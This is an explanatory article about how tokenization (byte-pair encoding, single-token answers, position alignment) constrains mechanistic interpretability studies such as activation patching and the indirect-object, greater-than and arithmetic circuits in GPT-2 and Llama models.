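# How tokenizer constraints shape which model behaviours researchers choose to study

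## What tokens are, and why one-token answers are easy to study

Language models read and write text in tokens. A token can be a whole word, part of a word, a group of digits or a punctuation mark. Every model has a fixed list of tokens, called its vocabulary, and a program called the tokenizer splits text into these tokens before the model receives it. Researchers who study how models work constantly have to account for these splits, because many of their methods give a clean result only when the name, number or answer under study is exactly one token. Behaviours that fit in one token are therefore easier to study.

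Most of these methods belong to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer a model's internal computation into steps a person can follow. Others belong to evaluation, where researchers score a model's answers.

### How text becomes tokens

Translation systems of the mid-2010s typically had a vocabulary of 30,000 to 50,000 whole words and handled words outside it badly. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) fixed this by adapting byte-pair encoding (BPE), a data-compression technique from 1994. BPE starts from single characters, finds the most frequent adjacent pair, merges it into a new unit, and repeats. The only setting is the number of merges. Llama, Gemma and Qwen2 use BPE, according to the *Tokenization algorithms* page of Hugging Face's documentation.

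A companion page, Hugging Face's *Byte-Pair Encoding tokenization*, uses a corpus small enough to work through by hand. It contains "hug" 10 times, "pug" 5 times, "pun" 12 times, "bun" 4 times and "hugs" 5 times. The starting vocabulary is the seven letters b, g, h, n, p, s and u. The most frequent pair is "u" + "g", which occurs 10 + 5 + 5 = 20 times across "hug", "pug" and "hugs". The next most frequent pairs are "p" + "u" with 17, "u" + "n" with 16 and "h" + "u" with 15. BPE merges "u" and "g" into "ug". "Pug" then no longer contains a separate "u", so "p" + "u" occurs only in "pun" and its count falls to 12. This makes "u" + "n" the most frequent pair.

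| Merge | Pair | Count | The five words afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | u + g | 20 | h·ug, p·ug, p·u·n, b·u·n, h·ug·s |
| 2 | u + n | 16 | h·ug, p·ug, p·un, b·un, h·ug·s |
| 3 | h + ug | 15 | hug, p·ug, p·un, b·un, hug·s |

After three merges, "hug" is one token and "pug" is still two, only because "hug" appears more often in the corpus. A fourth merge would make "pun" one token, with a count of 12, while "pug" and "hugs", each with a count of 5, would stay split. The merges depend on how often pieces appear together, not on what they mean. The split of "hugs" into "hug" and "s" resembles a grammatical division, but the same counting also produced the "un" in "pun" and "bun", which is unrelated to the prefix in "undo".

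Real vocabularies come from the same procedure at a larger scale. GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model still used in much interpretability research, has 50,257 tokens: 256 byte values as its alphabet, 50,000 merges and one end-of-text marker. Tokenizers split numbers especially unevenly. In an example from *Let's Build the GPT Tokenizer* (2025), a fast.ai guide, 127 is a single token while 677 and 804 each take two. Some digit strings have their own token because they were common enough in the tokenizer's training text, not because of any arithmetic property.

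### How a model scores the next token

Once the text is in tokens, the model looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. Every layer then reads the vectors, computes something, and adds its result back in. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, called this running sum the residual stream. At any token position it is the original vector plus the output of every layer so far. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, write one layer's update as

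$$h_i^l = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^l + f_i^l$$

where $h_i^l$ is the stream at position $i$ after layer $l$, $a_i^l$ is the output of attention, which brings in information from earlier positions, and $f_i^l$ is the output of a feed-forward network that works on one position at a time.

After the last layer the model multiplies the vector at the final position by an "unembedding" matrix with one column per vocabulary entry. The product is one number for each token, its logit. A function called softmax turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

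$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The logit difference is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one. If a model gives "Paris" a logit of 14 and "Rome" a logit of 11 after "The Eiffel Tower is in", the difference is 3, which makes Paris $e^3$, or about 20, times as likely as Rome, whatever the other 50,255 logits are. A component that adds 2 to the logit of every city leaves the difference at 3, while one that adds 2 to Paris alone raises the difference to 5 and the ratio to about 148. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) found a mean logit difference of 3.56 in GPT-2 small on the indirect object task, where the model must finish a sentence with the right one of two names.

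Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, argue that the logit difference is closer to what the model computes than the probability of the right answer is. The residual stream is a sum, and the logit difference is very nearly a linear function of it, so a researcher can attribute part of the difference to each component. Probability can't be divided this way, because adding 2 to a logit might raise the probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on where it started. However, the logit difference can be misleading when a change merely damages the model. The damage can lower the logit of a confident wrong answer, and the difference then rises as if the model had improved. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the two logits separately. Both the logit difference and this check require each answer to have its own logit.

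### Patching and circuits

A logit difference measures what a model prefers. To find which internal parts produce the preference, researchers use activation patching, which Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, lay out as three runs of the model:

1. Run it on a clean prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in", and save its internal values, called activations.
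2. Run it on a corrupted prompt, "The Colosseum is in", for which the answer is "Rome".
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one activation with the value saved from the clean run.

If the third run shifts back towards "Paris", the overwritten component carried information that distinguishes the two landmarks. Zhang and Nanda put the effect on a scale that typically runs from 0 to 1:

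$$\frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

If the logit difference is 3 on the clean run, −3 on the corrupted run and 0 after patching, the score is 0.5, which means that patching this one component restored half of the preference. The researcher repeats this for every component of interest and maps the results. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) still treats the method as a central experimental tool of the field, with the logit difference as a frequent measure.

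The usual product of such a search is a circuit. Wang and colleagues picture the model as a graph whose nodes are components, such as attention heads (the units within a layer that move information between positions), and whose edges are the interactions between them. A circuit is a subgraph responsible for some behaviour. Theirs had 26 heads. To judge whether a proposed circuit is any good, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, calculate its faithfulness:

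$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $C$ is the circuit, $N$ the full model, $\varnothing$ the model with every component knocked out, and $m$ a logit difference. A score of 1 means the circuit alone reproduces the full model's logit difference. So researchers use the logit difference both to look for components and to evaluate the circuit they find.

Patching picks up only what differs between the two prompts, and Heimersheim and Nanda stress that its results do not show how a model behaves outside the set of prompts tested. If researchers chose those prompts to suit the tokenizer, the finding covers only such text until someone tests further.

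### What these methods need from the text

The first constraint is the single-token requirement, the need for an answer that is one token long. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model with the toy vocabulary above prefers "hug" or "pug". "Hug" is one token and has its own logit, but "pug" has none because it is split into "p" and "ug". The logit of "p" mixes "pug" with "pun", which also starts with "p", and "ug" gets its score only at the next position, once "p" is in place. Multiplying the two tokens' probabilities gives the probability of the whole word, but that product depends on the residual stream at two positions, so the researcher can no longer simply add up the points each component contributes.

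Choosing single-token words is much simpler than handling words that span several tokens. Wang and colleagues filled their sentences with single-token names, places and objects, and Mueller and colleagues made sure that every name was one token in every model they tested. Zhang and Nanda reran a study of how a small model completes Python docstrings, the descriptions inside a function that list its arguments. The test functions consisted of random single-token English words, so they left out the names programmers often give arguments by joining several words with underscores.

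Patching also requires the two prompts to line up token by token, because an activation saved from one prompt is inserted at the matching position in the other. If one landmark's name takes four tokens and the other's takes three, every later word shifts by one position and the saved activation goes to the wrong word. Zhang and Nanda therefore assembled 145 pairs of factual prompts from two existing collections, with both prompts in each pair the same length under GPT-2's tokenizer. For cases where no aligned replacement exists, they mention adding random noise to the vectors of the key words instead of swapping the words.

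Falling back on noise can change the results. When they looked for the layers of GPT-2 XL that recall facts, noise produced a peak two to five times as high as word replacement did. They suspect that noise pushes the model into internal states unlike any that occurred in training, though they call their evidence tentative and don't claim that the noise results are illusory. When a word has the wrong length, the researcher therefore has to drop the example or use a method that may locate the behaviour differently.

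Averaging over many prompts raises the same difficulty. In *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) point out that averaging by position works only when all prompts have the same number of tokens and each position plays the same role in every prompt. Automatic methods commonly avoid this requirement by adding up each connection's scores over all positions, but then a connection that helps at one position and hurts at another can score near zero. On the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, allowing such cancellation changed 17.1% of the top-ranked 1% of connections, while rankings produced by the same method on different subsets of the data differed by only 3.9%.

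Haklay and colleagues then removed the need for prompts of equal length. They label spans of text by role, so that "war" in one prompt and "Black Plague" in another count as the same position, the subject. Across two models and three tasks, the circuits they found this way gave a better trade-off between size and faithfulness than circuits that ignored position. When language models wrote and applied the labels, the circuits were about as faithful as those found with human labels. This is good evidence that matching positions is more a convenience than a necessity, at least for prompts that share a common outline, which the labels still require.

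The third dependence concerns readouts, methods that translate an internal vector into words. The oldest, the logit lens, multiplies a vector from a middle layer by the unembedding matrix, as if the model had stopped there, and lists the tokens with the highest logits. Both the logit lens and the more recent Jacobian lens can list only vocabulary entries. Rai and colleagues reproduce an example in which the name Dursley reaches the model as "D", "urs" and "ley". After "Mr D", a lens could show at most "urs", which a reader has to recognise as the middle of a name. An idea that takes a whole phrase to express has no vocabulary entry, so neither lens can list it.

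### Trimming a dataset and choosing a subject

When a finding depends on the tokenizer in one of these ways, readers can ask what the method required of the text, what the researchers left out to meet that requirement, and whether the finding held when someone removed the requirement.

The requirement can exclude very different kinds of things. Sometimes it only removes examples from a dataset. When Zhang and Nanda tested arithmetic in GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, they kept the numbers to 250 or less for addition and subtraction and to 23 or less for multiplication, because large integers split into several tokens. They could still study the same task in the same model. The paper states the cut-off, so anyone who doubts that the result extends to larger numbers knows which ones to try.

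In other cases, the requirement determines which model or task gets studied. Mueller and colleagues left Gemma and Qwen out of their arithmetic circuit comparison because those models' tokenizers give every digit its own token. Using smaller numbers would not have solved the problem for two-digit sums, since even the smallest two-digit number takes two tokens.

Exclusions of this second sort are harder to count. Mueller and colleagues helpfully recorded theirs in a footnote, but a task that nobody selected leaves no such record. Wang and colleagues explain that they chose the indirect object task because it is linguistically meaningful and has an algorithm a person can interpret. Both reasons are sound, and neither concerns tokens. The task also happens to end in a single name that can be one token long. We can't tell from the paper how much that influenced the choice, or which other tasks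 would have been candidates if token length had not mattered.

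## Names in the indirect object task

GPT-2 small should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Mary is the indirect object, and John, who appears twice, is the subject. A person could solve the task by listing the names, crossing out any name that occurs twice, and writing the one that remains. Wang and colleagues wanted to find out whether the model does something similar, and which of its parts do it.

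Over 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 small scored the indirect object, which is the correct name, above the subject 99.3% of the time, but gave the correct name an average probability of only 49%. The average logit difference of 3.56 means Mary is about 35 times as likely as John, so most of the remaining probability must go to words that are neither name.

### The circuit in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. Ordinary activation patching can't distinguish a head that writes the answer from a head that feeds another head, because overwriting either one changes everything the model computes later. They therefore introduced path patching, which overwrites a head's output only along a chosen route, such as the direct route to the logits, and holds the other heads at their original values. The replacement values came from the same sentence with three unrelated names, so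 no name was repeated and there was no single right answer. If patching a route sharply lowers the logit difference, the route carries information the task needs.

Three heads in the late layers did most to favour the right name through their direct route to the logits. At the last word of the prompt, they put 59% of their attention on Mary on average, and they copy whichever name they attend to. Wang and colleagues named them Name Mover Heads. They then patched the routes into these heads and found four S-Inhibition Heads (S for subject), which reduce the Name Movers' attention to John. By patching the routes into the S-Inhibition Heads, they found the heads that detect the repeated name. The full circuit has 26 of the model's 144 heads, in seven classes.

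| Class | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous Token | 2 | At the word after the first "John", record that "John" came just before |
| Duplicate Token | 3 | At the second "John", find the first one |
| Induction | 4 | Also find the first "John", using the record left by the Previous Token Heads |
| S-Inhibition | 4 | Steer the Name Movers away from "John" |
| Name Mover | 3 | Copy "Mary" to the output |
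| Negative Name Mover | 2 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup Name Mover | 8 | Take over if the Name Movers stop working |

The S-Inhibition Heads pass on two signals: which name is the repeated one, and where it first occurred. By reversing each signal separately, Wang and colleagues found that the logit difference was close to

$$2.31\,P + 0.99\,T$$

where $P$ is 1 if the position signal is intact and −1 if it is reversed, and $T$ is the same for the identity of the name, with 0 for an unrelated name. With both signals intact the formula gives 3.30, against a measured 3.55. With only the position reversed it gives −1.32 (measured: −0.99), and the model prefers John. So the position of the repeated name matters more than twice as much as its identity, and positions in the model are token positions.

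The circuit alone kept 87% of the full model's logit difference, but a circuit can score well on this measure and still lack parts. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three Name Movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because the backup heads took over. They therefore added a stricter test, completeness, which requires the circuit and the full model to get worse by the same amount when the same heads are removed from both. The circuit passed for random sets of heads and for whole classes of heads. But when the researchers searched for the sets that would produce the largest gap, they found one of up to 3.09, nearly the whole of the original 3.56. The circuit is a good description of what GPT-2 small normally does on these prompts, but it isn't a full list of the heads the model can use.

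### Why every name is one token

Wang and colleagues generated their prompts from 15 templates, each of which could put either person first. They drew names from a list of 100 English first names, and places and objects from a hand-made list of 20 common words. According to an appendix, they used only one-token words so that the sequences would line up when they computed mean activations.

To disable an attention head, the researchers replaced its output with its average output at the same position over many prompts from the same template, because setting the output to zero gave noisy results. Suppose some prompts began "When Mary and" and others "When Dursley and", with Dursley split into "D", "urs" and "ley". The average at the third position would then mix outputs for "and" with outputs for "urs", so it would no longer correspond to one part of the sentence. The need to match positions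 is the only reason the paper gives for choosing one-token words, though measuring the logit difference between two names would have required one-token names anyway.

Restricting the prompts to one-token names may also affect which mechanism the researchers find. In the circuit, the Previous Token Heads copy information about the first "John" to the word after it, and the Induction Heads use that information to detect that the name has occurred before. Induction Heads are better known for continuing repeated sequences. If "urs" followed "D" the first time, they raise the logit of "urs" after the second "D". For a three-token name, the model would presumably need these heads both to complete the name and to detect that it had occurred before. Prompts with one-token names can't show how the model combines these two functions, or whether other heads perform one of them.

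### A standard task

Mueller and colleagues describe the indirect object task as one of the most studied in mechanistic interpretability. Their benchmark, MIB, has 40,000 prompts for the task and tests methods on four models: GPT-2 small, Llama-3.1 8B, Gemma-2 2B and Qwen-2.5 0.5B. Requiring names to be one token in all four models is a stricter filter than the original. A private test set contains names and objects that don't appear in the public data, so the benchmark tests whether a circuit generalises to new names, but only to one-token names.

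Mueller and colleagues chose two of MIB's four tasks, the indirect object task and arithmetic, because others had studied them extensively. They also included two less-studied multiple-choice tasks because they worried that a field that kept returning to the same tasks would improve only on a narrow set of text. In one of these, the model answers a question about the colour of an object that the prompt has just described, such as a brown box. The other, the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC), consists of grade-school science questions, and nobody had previously studied it with causal interventions.

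These tasks do relax one constraint. The questions differ in length, so the right choice sits at a different position in each prompt, and MIB lets methods that look for a particular concept select the position for each prompt. But the answer is still a single letter, A to D, and therefore one token. The tokenizer may not be the reason for this format, since Mueller and colleagues chose ARC because developers commonly use it to test models and it was already in multiple-choice form.

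The older indirect object task is still central. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition built on MIB, again with one-token names. It compares circuit-finding methods, including five that teams submitted. All five have scores for the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, but only one has a score for the science questions. This is probably because GPT-2 small can't answer the science questions, and it takes a lot of compute to analyse the larger models that can.

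Researchers rarely write down that token length influenced their choice of task, but Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi do so in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (May 2026), an audit of GPT-2 small. They list four advantages of the indirect object task: the model sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails, as they wanted; the templates vary in controlled ways; the task's circuit has already been studied; and the right answer is a single token, so success is easy to score.

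Their 300 prompts combined 29 names with eight objects and eight places. GPT-2 small got 79.7% right. This is compatible with the 99.3% above, because Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi required the model to write the correct name, not just score it above the other one. The model failed on 42 of the 45 prompts (93.3%) where the object was "the keys", but on only 19 of the 255 prompts (7.5%) with the other seven objects. Across five random versions of the dataset, the failure rate for "the keys" ranged from 75.0% to 93.3%.

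At first they suspected an internal feature associated with cryptographic keys, which was active on almost none of the other prompts. Removing it didn't improve accuracy on those prompts, which went from 6.7% to 4.4%. The cause remains unclear. Scoring could be part of it, since a model that continues "gave the keys to" with "the" fails an exact-match test even if it doesn't prefer the wrong name. The eight objects came from the original task's word lists, and researchers had treated them as interchangeable. Words of equal token length fit the same slot in a template, but the model may still respond to them very differently.

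### Grouping positions by role

Adding up each connection's scores over the whole prompt avoids having to match positions, but scores of opposite sign can cancel. A connection that scores 100 at the second "John" and −95 at the last word totals 5 and ranks below one that scores 10 at a single position. Haklay and colleagues also identify the opposite error, inflation. A connection that scores 4 at each of 15 positions totals 60 and outranks one that scores 50 at the single position where it matters. On the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, inflation changed 17.5% of the top-ranked 1% of connections, about as many as cancellation did.

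Ignoring positions also makes circuits larger than necessary, because each connection must be included at every position or at none. Haklay and colleagues measured this effect on the greater-than task, in which the model completes a range of years and every prompt has the same number of tokens. Circuits that could include a connection at only some positions were about as faithful as those that ignored position, with orders of magnitude fewer connections.

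For prompts of different lengths they use the role labels described earlier, which count both "war" and "Black Plague" as the subject. They call the ordered list of roles that covers a whole prompt a schema. The procedure has three steps. First, score every connection in each prompt, token by token. Second, add up the scores of all connections that run between the same two roles. Third, average over the dataset:

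$$g_S(e) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{x \in D} \; \sum_{e' \in f_x(e)} g_x(e')$$

Here $D$ is the dataset, $e$ is a connection between two roles, $f_x(e)$ is the set of token-level connections that $e$ stands for in prompt $x$, and $g_x$ is their score. The researchers build the circuit from the highest-scoring role-level connections, then translate it back into each prompt's tokens to test it.

The researchers measured how often the circuit and the full model gave the same top token. On the indirect object task, schema circuits reached high agreement at much smaller sizes than circuits that ignored position, in both GPT-2 small and Llama-3-8B. The same was true in Llama-3-8B for Winobias, which tests whether gender stereotypes influence which profession a model matches to a pronoun.

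The roles still had to come in the same order in every prompt, so Haklay and colleagues split the indirect object data into prompts that mention Mary first and prompts that mention John first. A single schema for both would have to put Mary and the first "John" in one role, which mixes up the two names the task is about. The single-token requirement also remained. For Winobias, they used 32 single-token professions, such as "nurse" and "lawyer", and measured the logit difference between the right profession and the wrong one.

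### Several mechanisms in one dataset

A schema still gives one circuit per dataset, which would be misleading if the model handled some prompts in one way and some in another. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested this by deliberately mixing two tasks. One was addition. The other was entity binding, where the model reads which object is in which box and must then name the object in a particular box. They extracted one circuit from each task and one from a half-and-half mixture, and measured their faithfulness in Llama-3.1-8B:

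| Circuit extracted from | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Equal mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Each single-task circuit is almost useless on the other task, so the model evidently solves the two tasks differently. Yet the mixture produced one circuit that does well on both. Of its connections, 28% were in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity binding circuit and 2% in neither. The high faithfulness scores alone would give a researcher no reason to suspect that the circuit contained two mechanisms.

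Rai and colleagues then looked for the same problem within single tasks. For the indirect object task, they wrote variants with three people instead of two, a passive verb, an extra sentence in the middle, the names in either order, or labels such as "Person X" in place of names. They extracted a circuit from each variant and tested it on comparable ones. This gave 136 pairs of variants across four tasks and three models.

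| Did the circuits work on each other's variant? | Indirect object task | All four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Both did | 3 | 43 |
| Only one did | 14 | 86 |
| Neither did | 4 | 7 |
| Total pairs | 21 | 136 |

In seven pairs of variants, neither circuit worked on the other variant, which is the strongest evidence of separate mechanisms. Four of those pairs come from the indirect object task. Pairs in which only one circuit worked on the other variant are harder to interpret, because one mechanism may include the other. Rai and colleagues also tried to recover such groups automatically by clustering prompts according to which connections mattered for each. This separated the variants in all seven of the clearest pairs, but for the other pairs, the resulting circuits were not consistently better separated than those from random groups.

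Different circuits don't always mean different mechanisms, though. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) studied a plain copying task, in which the model sees a sequence such as A B C D and later, after A B C, must write D. The researchers filled the sequences with tokens from four frequency bands, from rare to common, plus a mixed control, and extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models. The circuits looked specialised by frequency, but this apparent specialisation disappeared when the researchers tested each circuit on the other bands. In every model above the smallest, a core that most bands shared recovered at least 99% of circuit performance. When the researchers trained small models to follow two separate rules, the same procedure found both, which shows that it could detect real differences.

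This result is somewhat reassuring about the use of one-token names. BPE gives whole tokens to frequent strings, so a list of one-token names over-represents common ones, and here frequency made no detectable difference to the computation. But even the rare items in the experiment were single tokens, so it didn't test names that take more than one token.

The two studies are compatible. Rai and colleagues changed the structure of the sentence, whereas Bayat Makou and colleagues changed only its tokens. Rai and colleagues also compared how circuits performed on each other's prompts, not just whether they contained the same connections. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite Franco and colleagues (2026), who found that circuits for individual indirect object prompts fall into families that seem to follow the prompt's template.

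The tidy templates hid some of this variety. All 15 of the original templates had two people and an active verb, and the analysis produced one circuit for all of them. However, the first paper already contained a warning. When Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence that mentioned Mary a second time, GPT-2 small preferred John on 23% of prompts, up from 0.7%, and they noted that their analysis didn't cover how the heads behaved on those prompts.

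The tokenizer is only a small part of why earlier work missed multiple mechanisms. Rai and colleagues kept each prompt and its corrupted partner the same length in tokens, used only one-token numbers for addition, and still found several mechanisms. Someone could have run the same comparison in 2022 with one-token names. The habit of averaging over a dataset and reporting one circuit is a more direct explanation. Of these experiments, Rai and colleagues' "Person X" variant comes closest to using a longer name. The label takes two tokens, but the prompt ends with "gave a drink to Person", so the model still has to supply only the letter.

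### The case for a narrow task

Wang and colleagues defend their narrow focus by comparing it to the use of model organisms in biology, where detailed work on one species leads to discoveries that apply to others. The defence is reasonable, because patching changes one thing and holds the rest of the sentence fixed, which is much easier with a template than with text from the web. A well-studied task also lets researchers test new methods against something they partly understand, as Haklay and colleagues did with schemas. Simple, controlled tasks are normal in a young science, so researchers would probably still have started with short sentences and obvious answers even if every word in the language had been a single token.

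The analogy depends on whether the parts of the circuit appear elsewhere, and some do. The Previous Token, Duplicate Token and Induction Heads behaved as expected on sequences of random tokens, which have no grammar and no names. In GPT-2 medium, the next larger model, Wang and colleagues again found a small set of heads that write directly to the logits, though some of these heads did not attend to the two names. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite further studies that found consistent indirect object circuits across Pythia models of different sizes, and found that related tasks share components.

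The most systematic evidence complicates the defence. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted circuits for six tasks, including this one, in five models. Circuits made of attention heads and feed-forward blocks were consistent within a task: typically, 88.6% of the components that mattered for one prompt also mattered for at least half of the others. But knocking out a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than knocking out another task's circuit. With a second method of finding circuits, the gap was 5.4 points. In Llama-3.2-3B, the tasks shared mostly feed-forward blocks, and the few attention heads they shared had general-purpose roles.

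Parts that recur this widely help researchers who study one task in order to learn what individual heads do. They are less helpful for explaining how a model picks out Mary in particular, because much of a circuit may be machinery the model needs for almost any prompt. Li and Subramani also tried circuits made of individual neurons, which were far more specific to their task but varied from prompt to prompt. Only about 4% of the neurons that mattered for one prompt also mattered for at least half of the others.

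## Years and sums: when number tokens decide which model can be studied

Many English first names are single tokens, so researchers only had to check the list of names to move the indirect object task from GPT-2 to Llama, Gemma and Qwen. Tasks that use numbers are harder to move, and how a tokenizer splits numbers can determine which models a researcher can study.

### Three ways to split a number

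GPT-2 has single tokens only for frequent numbers. *Convergent Evolution* (2026), a study of how language models represent numbers, counts 819 single-token numbers between 0 and 999 in GPT-2. Later developers used fixed rules. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), newer Llama models and OpenAI's open models have a token for every number of one, two or three digits, while Qwen and the early Llama models give each digit its own token. Llama-3 splits longer numbers into groups of three digits, starting from the left.

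| Rule | Example models | 57 | 1700 | 1741 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By frequency | GPT-2 | 57 | 1700 | 17·41 |
| Up to three digits | Llama-3 | 57 | 170·0 | 174·1 |
| Digit by digit | Qwen 2, Gemma 2, Mistral | 5·7 | 1·7·0·0 | 1·7·4·1 |

*Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* cites work by Singh and Strouse (2024), who found that models do arithmetic less accurately when digits are grouped from the left than when they are grouped from the right or split individually. A plausible reason is that grouping from the left makes a token's place value depend on what follows. For example, the token "174" means 174 on its own but 1,740 at the start of 1741. Developers who want good arithmetic therefore have a reason to split every digit, which is the worst choice for a researcher who needs one-token answers.

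### The greater-than task

Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, gave GPT-2 small prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17". The prompt stops in the middle of the second year. GPT-2 has to supply only the last two digits, which form one token, so a single run of the model gives a probability for every possible end year in that century. A sensible model should favour years after 41. If $YY$ is the start year and $p_y$ is the probability of the two-digit ending $y$, the measure of success is

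$$\sum_{y > YY} p_y - \sum_{y \le YY} p_y$$

If GPT-2 gives a total probability of 0.90 to the endings 42 to 99 and 0.08 to the endings 00 to 41, its score is the difference, 0.82. Many endings are correct, but every candidate still needs to be one token.

Hanna and colleagues used 120 nouns for things that have a duration, such as "war" and "pilgrimage", and chose the years by three rules:

- The century runs from 11 to 17 and the start year from 02 to 98.
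- No start year may be a single token. This removes multiples of 100, and it is also why the dataset avoids the twentieth century. GPT-2 could in principle write "00" after "17", but it never sees that pair in ordinary text, because the tokenizer always turns 1700 into one token.
- The lowest and highest remaining years of each century are left out, so that every prompt has at least one right and one wrong ending that the tokenizer would normally produce.

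The dataset about wars therefore contains neither of the world wars. This omission matters little because the researchers wanted to know how GPT-2 compares numbers, and 1741 works as well as 1941 for that.

On 10,000 prompts, GPT-2 small scored 81.7%. The probabilities it gives to possible end years jump just after the start year and drop 15 to 20 years later, probably because the model has learned roughly how long wars and dynasties last.

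To find the circuit, Hanna and colleagues used path patching, with corrupted prompts in which the start year always ends in 01. When given a corrupted prompt, a component that normally favours years after 41 favours years after 01 instead. This makes wrong answers such as 1720 more likely, which lowers the score.

The circuit they found has seven attention heads and the last four of the model's 12 feed-forward blocks, numbered 8 to 11. The heads attend to the "41" in the start year and copy it to the end of the prompt. When the researchers applied the logit lens to the heads' outputs, the start year had the highest logit of any token in the vocabulary. Blocks 9 and 10 then raise the logits of later years, and block 11 raises those of roughly the first 50 years after the start. Block 8 works mainly through the blocks after it. Corrupting that indirect route lowered the score by 39%, while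 corrupting its direct route to the logits lowered it by only 14%.

Each of the 3,072 neurons in block 10 makes a fixed set of years more or less likely. No single neuron makes the comparison, but the ten most important ones together compute a rough version of greater-than.

The score was 72.7% when the circuit received correct prompts and the rest of the model received corrupted ones. By the paper's calculation, this was 89.5% of the original score. When the prompts were swapped, the score was −36.6%, meaning GPT-2 gave wrong years more probability than correct ones.

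The circuit also works beyond the original sentence. It recovered 98.8% of performance on "started in the year 1741 and ended in the year 17" and 88.9% on a price range in dollars. On a rising list of years it recovered only 67.8%, but adding one feed-forward block and two heads raised this to 90.3%. The circuit also activates when it shouldn't, as in "ended in the year 1741 and started in the year 17", where GPT-2 still predicts a later year. These tests vary the wording a good deal, but the answer is always the rest of a number the prompt has begun, so they don't show whether GPT-2 uses the same circuit to compare numbers of other lengths.

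### The same prompts in Llama-3

Haklay and colleagues found that GPT-2 small got 100% right on the greater-than task and Llama-3-8B got 0.0%, even though Llama-3-8B is more than 60 times as large.

Llama-3's tokenizer splits 1741 into "174" and "1". The prompt ends with "17", and in Llama-3's training text no digit directly follows that token, because the tokenizer would have included it in a group of three. A two-digit token therefore marks the end of a number. Haklay and colleagues report that the model outputs whitespace instead of a year and assigns low probability to the correct endings, so they studied this task only in GPT-2.

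The 0% score clearly doesn't measure the model's ability. In *All for One* (Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues, 2025), a study of mental arithmetic, the same Llama-3-8B got 99.4% of three-number additions right, so it can presumably also tell that 1752 comes after 1741.

The task could easily be adapted for Llama-3, but it would become a different task. If the prompt ended with "to the year 174", the model would have to supply only the last digit, so there would be ten possible endings instead of a hundred. If the prompt left out the second year entirely, the model would first write three digits, and so would compare decades before years. A researcher who found a different circuit in Llama-3 would then struggle to tell how much of the difference came from the model and how much from the new prompt. The original task allows a clean comparison only between models that split years as GPT-2 does.

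### Arithmetic and the choice of model

The answer to a sum also has to be one token, even though the prompt doesn't stop halfway through the number. Several recent studies state that this requirement determined which models or numbers they used.

Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, asked whether a model uses the same neurons for arithmetic when a problem appears as symbols, as a word problem and as Python code. They picked three Llama-3 models because their tokenizer encodes every integer from 0 to 999 as one token, which avoids "complications arising from multitoken numerical representations". They found a small set of neurons that all three formats share. When a model solved a problem in one format and failed in another, they copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than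 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction. They made every change at the last token of the prompt, just before the one-token answer.

Rai and colleagues studied several mechanisms within one dataset, including addition, and wanted to avoid "confounding the discovered circuit with multi-token decoding behavior". Mamidanna and colleagues define mental arithmetic as problems that a model can solve with a one-token response, which makes the format part of the task. In the MIB benchmark, Mueller and colleagues limited subtraction to positive results to keep answers to one token where possible, which excludes problems such as 13 − 25.

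| Study | Models used for arithmetic circuits | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Mueller and colleagues | Llama-3.1 8B | Two operands of up to two digits |
| Mamidanna and colleagues | Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B, Pythia-6.9B, GPT-J-6B | Operands 0 to 100, answers 0 to 999 |
| Rai and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | One-token operands and answers |
| Naganna and colleagues | Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.2-1B | One-token answers, 0 to 999 |

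Llama appears in every row because a model has to be able to add and to write each answer as a single token. Of the four models in MIB, only Llama-3.1 8B does both. GPT-2 small also writes these answers as single tokens, but it got 0% of the additions right, against 96% for Llama. Gemma-2 2B got 65% right and would have been a reasonable second model, but it makes each digit a separate token.

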